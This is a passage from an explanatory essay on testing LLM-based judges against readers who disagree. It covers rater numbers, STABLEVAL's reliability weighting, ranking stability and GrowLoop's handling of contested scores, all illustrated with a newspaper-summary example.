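| Jensen-Shannon distance | 1,000 ratings (100) | 2,500 ratings (100) |
| KL divergence | 2,500 ratings (100) | 25,000 ratings (100) |

Ignoring who gave each rating lowered the best number of raters for the average difference from 100 to 40. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the budget for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500.

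These figures support using more raters, but the newspaper shouldn't copy them directly. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per conversation covers only ten conversations. Ten were enough here because the researchers spread the errors at random across all the conversations. A real summariser might do well on council meetings and badly on football, and a test on ten articles could easily miss that. Both studies also compare a perfect model with a damaged one, while a developer usually has to choose between two imperfect ones.

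A dataset with few raters can also make it look as if fewer raters are needed than really are. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues kept only five of the 123 raters and repeated the analysis, the results resembled those for the toxic comments. They suggest this may be because both datasets had few raters. Resampling ratings from five people can't reveal opinions that none of the five hold.

The evaluator also has to decide how many people to recruit. Testing predicted distributions requires many people, while testing personalised predictions requires many ratings from each person. If the newspaper can collect 1,000 ratings, it could ask 20 readers to rate the same 50 summaries. But if a tenth of all readers share Carla's priorities, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 do, and then her view is missing from the ratings of all 50 summaries. If 1,000 readers each rated one summary instead,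 about a hundred would share her priorities, but nobody would have rated enough summaries to test a personalised judge.

A developer who only wants to know whether a judge can replace one rater can use fewer raters. In simulations of their test, Omar and colleagues found that panels of three used ratings most efficiently and that larger panels brought only modest gains. The test needs more items when each item has few ratings or when the labels are yes-or-no.

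### Simulated raters who want different things

Simulations are useful because the evaluator can build in a problem and see whether the method handles it. Omar and colleagues gave each simulated rater a personal bias towards certain labels, and their test still did better than the alternatives. They also simulated a bias shared by people and the language model, and they describe such shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings.

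Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, tested a method for ranking AI systems on both simulated and real raters. It assumes that each response has a hidden level of quality and that raters report it with varying reliability:

1. The program takes the majority vote as a first estimate of each response's quality.
2. For each rater, it estimates how often they report each level when the true level is, say, "good". The resulting table of probabilities is called a confusion matrix.
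3. It uses these tables to recalculate the probability of each quality level for each response, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. It gives each response its expected credit and averages the credits for each system.

Suppose good and bad summaries are equally common, and every rater is right 70% of the time. If two raters call a summary good and one calls it bad, the probability that it is good is

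(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

A majority vote would give the summary full credit, while STABLEVAL gives it 0.70. This score is the estimated probability that the summary's hidden quality is good, not the share of readers who would be satisfied with it. With enough raters, the score therefore no longer shows that a minority disagreed. If 70 raters call the summary good and 30 call it bad, the same calculation gives a probability of almost exactly 1.

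The reliability estimates also create a problem when a reader's priorities differ from most people's, as Carla's do. She will often disagree with the consensus, so the program will treat her as unreliable and give her votes less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could obscure real minority perspectives.

Their simulations couldn't reveal this weakness, because the simulated raters were strict, lenient or deliberately wrong about a quality that was the same for everyone. When 40% of raters were deliberately wrong, STABLEVAL ordered 99.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 98.8% for a majority vote. But with only three ratings per item, its scores were slightly less accurate than the majority vote's (a mean squared error of 0.0057 against 0.0048). A better first-stage test for the newspaper would simulate a readership in which 70% want to know about costs and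 30% about children, and check whether a method reports that split.

### Do rankings survive a change of raters?

Bonagiri and colleagues also propose a useful test for later stages. The evaluator ranks the systems using all the raters, ranks them again using a random subset, and compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau. The average over many subsets is the method's ranking stability. They applied this idea to four real datasets and reported how much each system's rank typically varied between subsets, where 0 means it never moved:

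| Material rated | Systems | Raters | Variation, majority vote | Variation, STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Abuse in conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual accuracy of news summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The new method was steadier for chatbot answers and less steady for medical summaries. Both results are weak because the analysis used only ten repetitions per setting, and the medical data had only 39 summaries with two raters each, so any subset left a single rater. The two zeros for news summaries are also weak evidence of stability. A ranking of two systems can change only if they swap places, and their scores under the majority vote were far apart, at 0.74 and 0.49. The two systems had also summarised articles from different collections.

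The paper proves that STABLEVAL's rankings become perfectly stable as the number of rated items grows. The proof assumes that raters fit the method's model, in which each response has one true quality and raters make their errors independently, but Ana and Carla don't fit it.

A method can also be stable because it gives some raters almost no weight. If Carla is one of them, removing her ratings changes almost nothing, so the method looks more stable than one that gives them more weight. An evaluator should therefore test stability among raters drawn at random from the whole readership, and separately check how the ranking changes when only parents or only budget-watchers rate the summaries. If those rankings differ, the editor should know, because a single stable ranking does not show the difference.

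### Classification with many votes

With a hundred votes per item, as in ChaosNLI, an evaluator can compare a method with a survey. The evaluator splits the votes on each item into two groups of fifty and uses the first group to predict the second. If 60% of people would say yes, the share of yes votes will differ between the two groups by about eight percentage points on average. A method that predicts the second group's share with the same average error is roughly as informative as asking fifty people, while an average error of 18 points is roughly equivalent to asking six.

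The method should also beat baselines that ignore the text. These are the average distribution in the training data, for methods that predict distributions, and each rater's most common answer, for methods that predict individual raters. Even a cruder baseline, the most common answer in the whole training set, outranked several of the systems in LeWiDi. Beating the baselines on one dataset wouldn't be enough, given Xu and Jurgens's warning about overfitting.

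To test predictions for new people, a developer has to leave some raters out of the training data completely. The 123 people who rated the same chatbot conversations would suit this well. The developer could train the system on ratings from 100 of them, then predict how the other 23 would rate conversations it hasn't seen. The test is worth running twice, once with nothing known about the new raters and once with a few of their earlier ratings. The first run shows whether the method can predict a new reader's ratings at all, and the second shows whether it can learn from few enough ratings to be practical. If the second works no better than the first, the newspaper has no reason to collect its readers' past ratings.

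### Ratings and the editor's decisions

The third stage repeats these tests on generated texts, with ratings still chosen from a fixed list. The evaluator now has to hold out articles and summarisers as well as readers, because otherwise a judge could do well by learning that one summariser usually gets a 4. The average pattern of scores is an especially important baseline here, because it accounted for most of the improvement from methods such as Human-Residual Steering. Pairwise comparisons also help, since a strict reader and a lenient one can still prefer the same summary.

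A method can pass all of these tests and still be too inaccurate for the decision that depends on it. Suppose the editor won't publish a summary if more than a quarter of readers would give it a 1 or a 2. For one summary the true share is 15%, so it should be published. If the evaluator tests the judge against three readers, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will give the summary a 1 or a 2. That is more than a quarter of the panel, so the test data will wrongly record rejection as the correct decision. With 20 readers, the chance of a wrong rejection falls to 7%. The evaluator should therefore compare the judge's decisions with those of a large panel, at the threshold the editor uses, and count wrong publications and wrong rejections separately, because the editor may consider one much more serious than the other.

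### When any reasonable score will do

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, developed directly for open-ended conversation. Its judge scores how human-like a chatbot's reply is. Three experts independently rated 712 replies as 0 (fatally flawed), 1 (poor) or 2 (good), and all three gave the same score to 364 of them (51%). Some of the disagreement was about what a good reply should do. For example, an expert who values emotional support might find a brief reply cold, while another might see it as respecting the user's boundaries.

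GrowLoop requires the judge to match the experts' score on replies where they agree, but only to give a plausible score where they disagree. It argues against matching the distribution of ratings because this treats both kinds of reply alike and rules out reasonable judgements that no rater made.

The judge works from a written list of criteria. Language-model agents drafted the list from 200 other replies that the experts had rated unanimously. The agents then compared the judge's scores with the experts', looked for recurring causes of error and revised the criteria. In one case, they found that the judge was rewarding relevant content that the user hadn't asked for, so they rewrote the criterion on length. The judge checks for fatal flaws first and gives a score of 0 to any reply that has one.

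Where the experts agreed, GrowLoop correctly picked the better of two replies, or recognised a tie, 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of nine alternatives. When ties didn't count, its lead shrank to two percentage points (87% against 85%). The comparison may favour GrowLoop, because the researchers used its criteria to generate the test conversations.

For the 348 replies on which the experts disagreed, the only evidence is two examples. In one, the three experts scored the reply 0, 1 and 2, and the judge's score fell within that range, as any score would have. In the other, all three experts found the reply acceptable or good, but the judge flagged a problem that none of them had raised, which was that the chatbot had made a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. That is a serious fault, and the judge may well have been right to flag it. But the researchers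 count both results as successes, so it isn't clear what would have counted as a failure.

Accepting any score within the human range makes the test too easy. On a scale from 0 to 2, a judge that always answers 1 would pass on every contested reply, because any range that spans two different scores includes 1. A judge that picked scores at random would pass at least two-thirds of the time. On the newspaper's scale from 1 to 5, every score except 1 would pass for Summary A. The test also becomes easier as the evaluator adds raters, because an extra rater can widen the range but never narrow it. If one more rater carelessly gave Summary A a 1, every score would pass.

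Three raters are also too few to sort the replies reliably into agreed and contested. If 80% of experts would give a reply one score and 20% another, three of them will all agree 52% of the time. So even if all 712 replies divided experts this way, about half would look unanimous, and about half did. The real replies surely vary in how much they divide experts, but some that looked unanimous must be contested ones on which the three experts happened to agree. The judge then has to match a score that other experts would dispute.

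The idea behind the two rules is still sensible, because a judge shouldn't be penalized for agreeing with one of two defensible opinions. A stricter version could require that a minimum share of raters consider the score reasonable, as the response sets of Guerdan and colleagues allow. Another option is to ask new readers whether a score and the reason for it are reasonable, without saying where they came from. Some would come from the judge, some from experts, and some would be random scores justified by a language model. If readers accept the random scores as often as the judge's, they are responding to fluent explanations rather than good judgement.

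### What doesn't carry over to free text

In the first three stages, everyone chooses from the same list of labels or scores. Free text has no such list, so the evaluator has to reduce the text to something countable, such as ratings, content units or preferences, and each reduction loses some information.

Giulianelli and colleagues measured variation in writing, which can occur without variation in rating, and vice versa. Four writers might produce similar summaries of the swimming-pool article, all mentioning the vote and the repairs, while readers are deeply divided over whether a summary should mention the children. Or the four might write very different summaries, and every reader might give each of them a 4. Showing that a summariser's outputs vary as much as people's therefore doesn't show that it satisfies a range of readers. Nor does a judge's ability to predict the spread of ratings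 show that it can recognise a good summary unlike any it has seen.

Readers also judge a summary on several criteria at once. Suppose a judge correctly predicts that 30% of readers will find a summary irrelevant and 30% will find it incoherent. If these are the same readers, 70% are satisfied on both counts, but if the two groups don't overlap, only 40% are. Separate predictions for each criterion can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator also needs to ask readers for an overall verdict. The criteria may also depend on one another. Mentioning the cost of repairs makes a summary more useful to Ana if the figure is right, but worse than useless if it is wrong. GrowLoop handles this by checking for fatal flaws, but it treats them all alike, and readers may disagree about which flaws are fatal.

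For answers that express opinions, an evaluator could ask people whether an answer represents their view. If a resident asks a chatbot whether the council was right to close the pool, Ana, Ben and Carla could each say how well the reply covers their own position. The question needs careful wording, because Carla might find her view fairly described in an answer whose conclusion she rejects. Length also matters, since a two-sentence summary has to leave out positions that a long answer can cover. If a judge will later replace these readers, it has to predict what new readers would say about new answers.

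### The case for starting with free text

There is a good argument for skipping the early stages. The newspaper wants to know whether a judge can predict its readers' reactions to its summaries, and tests on toxic comments or inference questions can't show that. A developer has to recruit readers for the final test anyway, and could spend the whole budget on them. Success on classification might even mislead, because classification tests reward matching a distribution of labels, which Lin and colleagues consider the wrong goal when no answer is correct. A method could also fail on bare labels but work on summaries, where readers can explain their scores. In LeWiDi, raters' explanations of their labels improved predictions on the two datasets that included them.

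The results for Human-Residual Steering give this argument some support, since training on one benchmark usually transferred badly to another. But they show only that a trained judge is often hard to reuse, not that a method that works well on one task will work badly on another.

The main weakness of starting with free text is that failures are hard to explain. If a judge predicts readers' reactions badly, the cause could be the judge, a vague question, too few readers or an unusual set of articles. Successes can be misleading too. A simple simulation that included a judge that always answers 1 would have exposed the problem with GrowLoop's rule for contested replies before any expert had rated a reply.

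Simulations and existing classification datasets take little effort to use, so a developer can find faults with them while collecting a small sample of readers' ratings. If the results conflict, the developer should give more weight to the sample. A judge's usefulness to the newspaper depends on whether it repeatedly predicts new readers' reactions to new summaries, not on how well it does on toxic comments.

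Researchers could settle much of this dispute by testing a dozen methods on both classification tasks and summaries. If the methods that best predict votes on the classification tasks also best predict readers' reactions to the summaries, the early stages are a good filter. If the two rankings are unrelated, classification results are a poor reason to choose a method for free text, and the money would be better spent on collecting readers' reactions.
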